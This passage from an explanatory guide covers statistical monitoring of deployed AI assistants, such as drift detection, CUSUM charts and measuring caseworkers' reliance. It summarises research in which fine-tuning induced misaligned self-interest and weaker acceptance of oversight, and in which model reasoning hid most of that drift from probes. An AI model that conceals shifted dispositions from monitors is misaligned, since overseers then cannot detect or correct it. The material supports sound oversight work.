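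Microsoft detects drift using categories that people can interpret. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which monitors an assistant in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. After each session, a language model labels the user's intent, the subject, the expected output and other features. These labels and directly measured properties, such as length, make up 21 dimensions. Only the labels leave the protected environment, and software totals them every day.

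For each dimension, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The rise in self-employed claims would score 0.22. Because these distances are hard to interpret, the software compares each one with the average distance after shuffling the shares among the categories 50,000 times. The overall score gives more weight to dimensions that experts consider important and less to dimensions that largely repeat each other.

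ProxyDrift compares live traffic with the company's test set rather than with last month's traffic. This helps check whether an old set of probes still resembles what users ask. But a model assigns the labels, so an update to that model could look like a change in the users.

An input alarm is a good reason for the agency to grade more drafts from the group that has grown. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the drafts are still good, because the assistant may have changed.

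### Sending the same cases every day

Probe sets cover part of this gap by keeping the inputs fixed. *PRISM*, by Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), describes a system that their employer, the chatbot company Yellow.ai, ran on 35 business assistants for three weeks.

PRISM uses a language model to write test conversations from a plain-language list of requirements, and the operators edit them. Each assistant had 52 tests on average. Each test has specific pass criteria, such as looking up the customer's product before asking why they want to cancel. Every day, software replays the customer's side of each conversation and gives prepared answers when the assistant calls a tool. A model judge then checks the transcript. If a test that used to pass now fails, a model rewrites the part of the prompt that seems responsible, and an operator reviews the change.

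PRISM found a failure in seven of 735 daily runs, across four of the assistants, and repaired all seven within 24 hours. Chaitanya and Gundakaram call this 99% production reliability, but that is the share of test runs without a failure, not of real conversations that went well. They also have no independent count of the problems PRISM missed.

Some of the seven failures may have been chance. PRISM ran about 38,000 tests in the three weeks. If each had a one in 5,000 chance of failing at random, seven or eight would fail on average without any drift. The failures came from only four assistants, which points to real problems with those assistants, although a few fragile tests would produce the same pattern. The agency should therefore rerun a failed probe several times before anyone changes the prompt.

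Prepared tool answers make probes repeatable, but they hide faults in the real tools. If the tax authority renames a column and earnings come back empty, the agency's drafts will be wrong, but every probe that uses prepared answers will still pass. At least some probes should run through the complete live system, using fictitious claimants.

Someone also has to keep the expected answers up to date. If the savings limit rises and nobody updates them, a probe with €12,000 in savings will pass while the assistant still uses the old limit and fail once someone corrects the assistant.

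### Comparing two versions

After an update, the agency can compare the old and new versions on the same probes. The simplest measure is the share of probes whose type of outcome changes, as defined in *RADE*. If 14 of 400 probes go from a draft to a referral or the reverse, the share is 3.5%. *RADE* recommends running each update on both a permanent set of probes and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions.

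A result of 3.5% means little until the agency knows how often a single version gives different answers to the same questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% in 2023 when they asked the same version of a model again. The agency should run the old version twice and use the difference between the runs as its noise level.

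If the probes have known answers, a paired test can show whether the new version is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the probes that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions are equally good, either version is equally likely to be the one that got each of these probes right.

Suppose the old version gets 960 of 1,000 probes right and the new one gets 945, with 25 probes that only the old version gets right (b) and 10 that only the new one does (c). If the two versions were equally accurate, each of these 35 probes would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of 25 or more heads in 35 tosses is 0.8%, so the new version is very probably worse. If the agency instead compared 96% with 94.5% as if they came from separate sets of cases, the p-value would be about 6%, and it might approve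 the update.

Detecting a drop in accuracy with 80% power takes roughly 6.2 × f/δ² probes, where f is the share of probes that flip in either direction and δ is the size of the drop. If 5% of probes flip, the agency needs about 770 probes to detect a two-point drop. Kübler and colleagues found that drops as small as 0.3% can be statistically significant on large benchmarks. They test methods for running models more cheaply and advise removing examples that are unlikely to flip. This saves money when the possible damage is familiar, but it is riskier for monitoring because an unexpected vendor update may break a probe that has never failed before.

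Sending one probe many times can help with borderline claims. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes storing the distribution of answers as a baseline and measuring later changes by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. Suppose the assistant drafts 90 refusals, eight requests for documents and two grants in 100 runs, then 75, ten and 15 in a later 100. The distance is (0.15 + 0.02 + 0.13)/2 = 0.15. Two samples of 100 from an unchanged assistant would typically differ by about 0.04. The agency should compare each new distribution with the first one as well as the latest, or it will overlook a change that builds up slowly.

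The result also depends on how software sorts the answers into categories. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model to rate a borrower whose correct rating was medium risk, some answers began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. Those answers counted as wrong when the software used only the first rating, but every answer to that prompt counted as right when it used the whole text.

Poorly chosen probes can make a change in behaviour look like a loss of ability, as the best-known comparison of versions shows. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that one task, which asked whether a number was prime, used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always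 answering yes to nearly always answering no would appear to have lost an ability it never had. They also objected that the study had counted code as broken because the newer version put formatting marks around it. The change in behaviour matters to anyone whose software depends on it, but it didn't show that the model had become less capable. Similarly, if all of the agency's probes were claims that it should refuse, a general shift towards granting claims would look like a collapse in quality.

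### A test for changes in disposition

An update can also change a model's behavior on tasks it wasn't meant to affect. Kaplan built an instrument that measures changes in a model's "dispositions", which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. The instrument also estimates its own precision.

The instrument has 30 questions about self-interest, for instance whether the model would take more access than its task requires, and 30 about accepting human oversight. A model rewrote each question in six ways, which gives 180 probes per topic. The instrument also includes 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model classifies the answers, and the score is the share it classifies as aligned, meaning they show the desired behaviour.

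Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models, and only 2% to 16% came from the classifier. Adding questions is therefore a better way to improve precision than improving the classifier.

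The instrument could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 points in the first two topics and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, depending on the model and settings. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a two-point change in self-interest would take about 80 to 900 questions instead of 30.

Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how much its share of aligned answers on self-interest fell compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice.

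| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

With reasoning on, the instrument detected nothing until the harmful share reached 90%. Tests with reasoning off and readings of the model's internal state both showed that the model had already changed. Even 256 tokens (a few sentences) of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift when the harmful share was 75%. An agency that runs its probes with reasoning on, then shortens the reasoning on the live assistant to save money, could miss such a change completely, so it should test every setting it uses.

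An overall average can hide drift too. In an early trial with seven topics, the combined score didn't change, although the scores for self-interest and oversight did. Kaplan's results come from two small models and deliberate training, so they don't show how often vendor updates cause this kind of drift. Kaplan does cite one case from real use, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

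### Testing graded drafts against a tolerated drop

Probes show only how the assistant handles chosen cases, so the agency has to test the grades from its weekly sample to find out whether the assistant has become worse at real claims.

Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of hypothesis tests. The first asks whether the data have changed. If they have, the second asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ:

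H<sub>0</sub>: M<sub>0</sub> − M<sub>1</sub> ≤ τ, against H<sub>1</sub>: M<sub>0</sub> − M<sub>1</sub> > τ.

M<sub>0</sub> is the performance before deployment, and M<sub>1</sub> is the current performance. If the second test is positive, the organisation looks for the groups that the decline affects most.

Suppose the agency tolerates a drop of one percentage point from a known baseline of 96% correct. In four weeks, reviewers find 48 errors in 800 drafts, or 6%. That is 2.9 standard errors above the old error rate of 4% (p ≈ 0.002), but only 1.3 above the tolerated 5% (p ≈ 0.10). The agency can be confident that the assistant has become worse, but not that its accuracy has dropped by more than one point.

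Testing against a fixed limit protects against slow decline. If the error rate rises by half a point each quarter, it can go from 4% to 6% in a year without triggering an alert set for changes of more than one point from the previous quarter. A fixed limit of 5% would expose the problem.

A third test uses the inputs and the correctness of the answers together. Suppose the error rate for the self-employed rises from 13% to 23% while the rate for employees falls from 3% to 1.9%. The overall rate stays at 4%, but the self-employed now get a larger share of the errors, which this test could detect.

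Checking the input data before testing performance makes sense for the fixed predictive models that Dolin and colleagues have in mind, but not for an assistant that a vendor can alter. A vendor update can change the assistant's performance while the inputs stay the same, so the input tests may give no reason to test performance. The agency should test performance every week, whatever the input tests show.

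### CUSUM, worked in full

Testing each week separately ignores evidence that accumulates across weeks. If the agency expects eight errors in a sample of 200, 11 errors in one week are unremarkable, but 11 in each of six successive weeks suggest that the error rate has risen. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a search for the moment when a stream of scores changes.

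The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard way to do this. The agency chooses the rate that it considers normal, 4%, and the rate that it wants to detect, 6%. Each graded draft then adds a weight to a running total. The weight is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 6% than at 4%:

- An error adds ln(0.06/0.04) = 0.405.
- A correct draft subtracts 0.021, because ln(0.94/0.96) = −0.021.

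The total can't fall below zero: S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + w<sub>t</sub>), where w<sub>t</sub> is the weight of draft t. When S reaches the alarm level h, the agency investigates.

Suppose the total is zero and a reviewer finds an error, which raises it to 0.405. Ten correct drafts then lower it to 0.195, and a second error raises it to 0.600. Without the second error, ten more correct drafts would have returned the total to zero. At the old rate, a sample with eight errors and 192 correct drafts has weights that add up to −0.80, so the total usually stays near zero. After the drift, a sample has 12 errors and 188 correct drafts, and the sum is +0.91, so the total tends to climb.

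The average weight per draft is μ<sub>0</sub> = −0.0040 at an error rate of 4% and μ<sub>1</sub> = +0.0045 at 6%. Standard approximations give the average number of graded drafts until an alarm:

- After drift to 6%: (h + e<sup>−h</sup> − 1)/μ<sub>1</sub>.
- Between false alarms at 4%: (e<sup>h</sup> − h − 1)/|μ<sub>0</sub>|.

These come to roughly 450 and 4,000 drafts for h = 3, and roughly 880 and 35,700 for h = 5. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the formulas ignore how far the last error pushes the total past the alarm level. The table converts the estimates to time at 200 reviews a week and adds two simpler rules for comparison.

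| Rule | Average time to detect 6% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, alarm at 3 | 2¼ weeks | 20 weeks |
| 13 or more errors in a week | 2⅓ weeks | 17 weeks |
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | 4½ weeks | 3½ years |
| 15 or more errors in a week | 4½ weeks | 15 months |

At the lower alarm level, CUSUM is hardly better than counting errors each week. At the higher level, it detects drift as quickly as the weekly limit of 15 errors, with about a third as many false alarms. But it takes longer to detect drift at the higher level than at the lower one, so the assistant produces about 1,760 extra bad drafts before the alarm instead of 900.

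Doubling the alarm level would roughly double the delay again, but the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the level. The last time the CUSUM total was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the drift began, and the agency can compare it with the dates of prompt edits and model updates in the log.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 5%, the same weights take about five weeks to raise an alarm at level 3 and 13 weeks at level 5. If it rises to 10%, an alarm at level 3 takes less than a week.

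The chart is sensitive to mistakes in the baseline. Even after a year of grading, the agency knows its normal rate only to within about 0.4 percentage points. If the true rate has always been 4.4% instead of 4%, false alarms at level 5 come about every 48 weeks rather than every three and a half years. The calculation also assumes a random sample.

A CUSUM chart of a model judge's grades would detect the drift much faster, because the judge can grade all 20,000 drafts. If the chart is weighted for the earlier judge's flag rates (8% before the drift and 9.5% after it) and the alarm level is 8, it would detect the change after about 4,800 drafts, a little over one working day, and give a false alarm roughly every two years. A small drop in the judge's specificity would also set off the alarm, so the agency could use the chart as an early warning and have people grade a few hundred drafts before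 it acts.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines human and model grades in one sequential test. In a simulation where a question-answering model started to receive questions it couldn't answer, adding another model's grades to scarce human ones triggered an alarm sooner. The gain was larger when the grading model was better. The same gain has not yet been demonstrated on unplanned drift.

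### Monitoring X-ray software at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods in British hospitals. It ran two commercial AI products on 898 past chest X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another to simulate daily use. FAMOS monitored the images, the products' findings, and how often human readers agreed with those findings.

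For the images, the method used embeddings and flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust as unusual. Most of these had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient, so the method is useful for finding images to check. But the count is a poor measure of drift. The researchers had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images, so the method would flag a little under a tenth of them whether or not there was drift.

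FAMOS monitored the findings with a CUSUM chart adjusted for each patient's age and sex. A statistical model first estimated how likely the product was to report, for example, an enlarged heart in a patient of that age and sex. The chart then accumulated evidence that the odds of such a report had doubled or halved. Luis and colleagues set the alarm levels with 5,000 simulated runs per finding, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

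Four findings triggered an alarm, three for one product and one for the other, although neither vendor had updated its model. Eighty charts with a 5% false alarm rate would produce four alarms by chance on average, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts. They also had no correct diagnoses to compare with the findings, so they couldn't tell whether accuracy had changed. They couldn't use data from the second trust because the platform deleted the raw records after 30 days, before the team had extracted them.

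Agreement between readers and the AI stayed level at the first trust. At the second, a regression across four readers showed agreement rising from about 70% to just over 80% over ten sessions (p = 0.02), but no single reader's CUSUM crossed its limit. Without correct diagnoses to check against, the rise could mean that the readers had become less careful or that they had learned when the AI was reliable.

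FAMOS showed that hospitals can run such monitoring, with results on a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrives. It didn't show that a stable number of positive findings means stable accuracy. A product that begins to miss ten tumours and report ten that don't exist will produce as many positive findings as before. At the agency, the higher savings limit should reduce the share of refusals in April, so a steady share would be a bad sign.

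*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on tasks with known answers, reports that they became less accurate within the first 20 turns of a conversation, even when the tasks got no harder. Their replies remained coherent and became more alike, so measures of coherence and stability improved while accuracy fell. None of the drift detectors passed the experiment's tests for timely and reliable warning. An assistant that refuses every claimant with more than €10,000 in the same clear, well-organised letter would also appear stable on these measures.

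## Measuring whether users rely on the assistant too much or too little

A wrong draft harms a claimant only if a caseworker accepts it. The agency therefore needs to know how often its caseworkers accept wrong drafts and how often they reject right ones. The share of all drafts that caseworkers accept is the easiest figure to take from the logs, but it measures neither rate.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

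Suppose the agency has two teams, North and South. Each team has 20 caseworkers and receives 1,000 drafts a week, of which 960 are right and 40 contain a material error. North accepts 95% of the right drafts and 20% of the wrong ones. South accepts 92% of both.

| Per week | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 912 | 883 |
| Right drafts rejected | 48 | 77 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 8 | 37 |
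| Wrong drafts rejected | 32 | 3 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 92% | 92% |

The acceptance rates are identical, but South sends out more than four times as many wrong decisions. Because so few drafts are wrong, users could have a 92% acceptance rate however carefully they check them.

Drift makes the acceptance rate even more misleading. If the share of wrong drafts rises from 4% to 6% and the teams' habits stay the same, North's acceptance rate falls to 90.5% while South's stays at 92%. A manager who treats acceptance as success would ask North what had gone wrong, even though North now lets through 12 wrong drafts a week and South lets through 55.

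### Two rates from the graded sample

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong drafts that users accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right drafts that they reject. North has an over-reliance rate of 20% and an under-reliance rate of 5%, compared with 92% and 8% for South. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses similar measures for AI-generated work and also counts doubting error-free output as under-reliance.

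The agency can calculate both rates from the random sample that its reviewers already grade. The reviewers grade each draft as the assistant wrote it, then grade the final decision, which software finds by the draft number. A wrong draft counts as accepted if its material error is still in the final decision. For example, a draft that uses an old savings limit counts as accepted if the caseworker corrects the claimant's street name but leaves the limit in place.

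In four weeks, reviewers grade 800 drafts and can expect 768 right ones and 32 wrong ones. Suppose caseworkers rejected 38 of the right drafts and accepted 16 of the wrong ones. The under-reliance rate is 4.9%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The over-reliance rate is 50%, with a wider margin of 17 points either way because there are only 32 wrong drafts.

If a model judge is used to find the missing wrong drafts, people have to confirm the errors before the over-reliance rate is calculated. The judge described earlier flags 640 wrong drafts and 960 right ones a week across the agency. If all caseworkers behaved like those in North, they would accept 128 of the wrong drafts and 912 of the right ones, or 65% of everything the judge flagged. Treating every flagged draft as wrong would therefore give an over-reliance rate of 65%, when caseworkers accepted only 20% of the drafts that were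 actually wrong.

Researchers often define reliance more strictly, based on what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. By this definition, a caseworker who hadn't heard about the new savings limit and would have refused the claim anyway isn't over-relying on the draft. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants worked in several steps, typically deciding, seeing the advice and then deciding again.

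The agency's logs don't contain that first decision, because caseworkers see the draft as soon as they open a claim. The software could record it by withholding the draft for a random 1% of claims until the caseworker enters a provisional decision. This would also show how often caseworkers are wrong without help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that some researchers skip reliance rates and compare people's results with AI to their results alone. If caseworkers make errors in 7% of decisions alone and 3% with the assistant, the assistant helps even if they miss half of its errors.

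But asking caseworkers to decide first may change the behaviour the agency wants to measure. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Caseworkers may therefore over-rely on the assistant more on ordinary claims than on the 1% where they decide first.

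### Too few wrong drafts to judge one person

Measuring an over-reliance rate near 50% to within ten points takes 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1² ≈ 96 wrong drafts. A caseworker sees about two a week, so collecting enough for one person would take 48 weeks. Reviewers would have to grade all 2,400 of that person's drafts from those weeks to find them. The weekly sample of 200 drafts contains only eight wrong ones from the whole agency, so it would take 92 years to collect 96 for an average caseworker.

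The same sample yields 96 wrong drafts across the agency in 12 weeks. Collecting that many from a single team of 20 would take more than four years, so the agency has to measure large groups or grade more drafts from the teams it wants to compare. Changes over time are also hard to detect. If caseworkers go from accepting half of the wrong drafts to accepting two-thirds, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 105 wrong drafts from each period to detect the increase. Collecting them takes 13 weeks of grading before the change and, if the error rate has risen to 6%, nine weeks after it.

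Grading more of the drafts that the software marks as doubtful finds more errors, but they may be the ones that caseworkers catch most easily. Suppose each week there are 400 wrong drafts in the doubtful group and 400 in the other group, and caseworkers accept 20% of the first and 80% of the second. The true over-reliance rate is then 50%. Reviewers who grade 100 drafts from each group find about 40 errors in the doubtful group and two in the other, and without weights they would report 23%. Weighting each error by the number of drafts in its group makes the estimate correct on average, but the two errors from the other group then carry half the weight.

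### Planted test errors

If the logs contain too few errors to measure reliance, a deployer can plant some. Anthropic did this in a study of Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and that partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

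The test changed only the text on the screen, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Those who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these approval prompts with an automated check. Still, the command was clearly dangerous and the sample was large, so it is hard to argue that asking for approval guarantees that users will review the command.

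The agency could give each caseworker one planted draft every four weeks. That would produce 100 planted drafts a week, enough to estimate the agency's over-reliance rate to within about ten percentage points every week instead of every 12 weeks. A team of 20 would need 19 weeks to reach the same precision. Giving each caseworker one planted draft a week would be faster but would distort the result. Caseworkers would see three wrong drafts in 51 instead of two in 50, which raises the error rate from 4% to 5.9%, and the test itself might make them more alert.

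Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A letter addressed to the wrong country would test whether caseworkers look at the draft, but not whether they would notice an outdated savings limit. The best source of errors is the agency's own graded sample. Reviewers can copy past errors from it into invented claims, in roughly the same proportions. The agency should then compare the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch with the share of real errors they catch. If they catch 80% of the planted errors and 50% of the real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the tests.

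Testing employees with planted errors deceives them, even if mildly, and can harm claimants. If the agency altered the draft for a real claim, a missed error could deprive someone of housing support, and even a caught one could delay the decision. The agency can avoid this harm by inventing claimants, as long as the software stops the decision before it reaches the payment system, the post room or the tax authority. The agency should test that the software does this before planting the first error. It also has to exclude planted drafts from its error rate and from any examples it gives the assistant.

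The agency should tell caseworkers in advance that tests take place, who sees the results and what the results can't be used for, but not which drafts are tests. It should give them the answer as soon as they sign a test draft, so that a missed error doesn't leave them with a false idea of the rules. If the tests were secret and caseworkers found out, they could become unwilling to report errors at all, though secrecy would let the agency avoid an awkward conversation with staff representatives.

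Using the results against individuals would be unfair and unpopular. If every caseworker misses half of the planted errors, one in 16 will miss four in a row by chance. In an office of 400, 25 people would look negligent after 16 weeks despite being no worse than their colleagues.

### Time, edits, sources and questions

Because wrong drafts are scarce, deployers may prefer signals that every interaction produces. The agency's logs show how long a caseworker took, how much of the draft they changed, whether they opened the cited regulation, and whether they asked any follow-up questions. These signals are easy to collect and available immediately, but each can overstate or understate reliance.

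If a caseworker signs a refusal after four seconds, that is good evidence that they didn't read it, but 40 seconds can be enough for someone who already knows the claim. Comparing signing times with the graded sample can also mislead. Caseworkers who catch an error need time to correct it, so those drafts will take longer to sign even if everyone read equally carefully. The time until the first edit or click is a fairer measure.

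Time pressure doesn't necessarily make people follow wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, with and without time pressure. In both conditions, they gave up a correct assessment because of wrong AI advice in about 7% of AI-supported assessments. There were only 38 such cases, too few to rule out a moderate difference in frequency between the conditions. The experts' estimates were, however, further from the truth under time pressure.

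Edit distance counts the characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. It is a common measure in studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But it doesn't measure how important the edits are. Changing the savings limit from €10,000 to €16,000 may reverse the decision, yet it adds only one character to the count, far fewer than the 40 that a friendlier greeting may add without affecting the decision.

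PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. But 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, so some must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. A monitor that counted only unedited drafts would have missed those cases. Asking the physicians wouldn't have helped either, since 75% said the drafts were safe.

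Opening the sources seems more reassuring, because careful readers do it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether checking sources protects people from false reliance. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an assistant that showed its answer and sources. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own.

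The assistant raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong, the sources made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the right answer against wrong advice | Switched to the right answer after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the assistant | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

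The numbers in the middle column are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the sources less critically. Even so, the agency should expect the same problem in April. A conscientious caseworker who opens the cited document will find the March regulations, under which €12,000 is over the limit. The log will show that the caseworker checked the source, even though the refusal is wrong.

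Follow-up questions can show that a user is probing an answer. The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) looked for 11 such habits in 9,830 conversations with several exchanges. When Claude produced a document, code or another finished piece of work, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question its reasoning (3.1 points). Polished output may discourage checking, but people may also test the code or show the document to a colleague, which the conversation doesn't record. The study's framework includes 13 more habits that can't be observed in the chat. At the agency, a caseworker who looks up the savings limit in a printed handbook would likewise appear not to have checked it.

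Users who ask more questions aren't always more doubtful. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a high potential to distort a user's picture of reality usually escalated, with users seeking confirmation and building on it. Judged by message count, these users would have seemed highly engaged.

Automatic approval, where users let the assistant act without asking, is the clearest of the five signals because it means nobody checked beforehand. It doesn't show whether anyone watched the work or inspected the result. Requiring approval is also weak evidence that users check carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often.

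Before the agency relies on any of these signals, it should test them on drafts that people have graded. Suppose that after 12 weeks it has 96 wrong drafts, of which caseworkers caught 48 and missed 48. If they opened the regulation for 25 of the caught drafts and 24 of the missed ones, opening it is useless as a sign of checking. If they opened it for 38 of the caught drafts and 10 of the missed ones, it is worth tracking every day.

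### Experiments with current language models

Planted errors also mislead people trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

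Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI. Physicians in the comparison group benefited from good advice, so part of the gap is help that the others didn't get rather than harm from following bad advice. A later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, to test whether accuracy cues help. The cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

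Published rates of over-reliance vary widely, partly because researchers use different denominators. The physicians in the dermatology experiment gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were initially right and the assistant was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* divides by all AI-supported assessments, including those where the AI was right. By that method, the dermatology rate would be 17 of 736 (2.3%) and would look much better than the pathologists' 7%. Anyone comparing the agency's rate with a published one should first check that both use the same denominator.

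Several studies found more under-reliance than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that answered questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Middling teams balanced their reliance best, while a strong team relied on AI too little and a weak one too much. Teams were also more likely to stick with a wrong answer when one AI agreed with it. In those cases, they failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

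The dermatology data show the same pattern. Physicians ignored correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have helped, so they lost more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. Part of the difference comes from the assistant's accuracy, since a more accurate assistant gives people less bad advice to follow and more good advice to ignore.

Low use of an assistant's drafts in workplace logs can't be counted as under-reliance unless someone checks whether the unused drafts were good enough to use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of AI drafts. Revising the prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that many of the early drafts weren't worth using. The software also wrote drafts for every message, including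 the 80% that received no reply.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how the accuracy of a chatbot's suggestions affects the guidance non-profit caseworkers give on programmes such as food stamps. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest client scenarios. During a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, however, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time. An agency that monitors only for over-reliance could miss this decline.

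Over-reliance is harder to find in ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. A classifier could hardly tell their notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, so the specialists apparently didn't copy its text wholesale. But they could still have accepted a few wrong assessments, which would barely change the overall pattern of the notes.

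In most experiments, the AI is also wrong more often than in office work. It was wrong in half of the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial and in four of 18 drafts in the study of patient messages, compared with one in 25 at the agency. People who see errors constantly have more reason to stay alert, so laboratory studies could underestimate how often caseworkers accept the AI's errors. They could also overestimate it, because caseworkers answer for their decisions and know the rules better than most participants know their test material. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. Since these differences could bias the laboratory rates in either direction, the agency has to measure its own.

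### Logs from large numbers of users

Developers can observe users' habits in far more conversations than any experiment includes, but they usually don't know which answers were right. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for harm. One model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for potential harms such as confirming delusions or making moral decisions for the user. The stronger model also rated reliance and dependency, from using Claude as one resource among many to being unable to function without it.

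About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Conversations with higher dependency also had a higher potential for harm. The researchers then looked for signs that harm had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and actions that users regretted or based on false beliefs in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice rarely return to the chat to report it.

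The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". If the agency used a model to rate its caseworkers' dependence, it should check how many of the serious cases the model finds.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how programmers supervise Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary as they gain experience. The rise in sessions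 without approval would look like growing over-reliance if it were measured alone.

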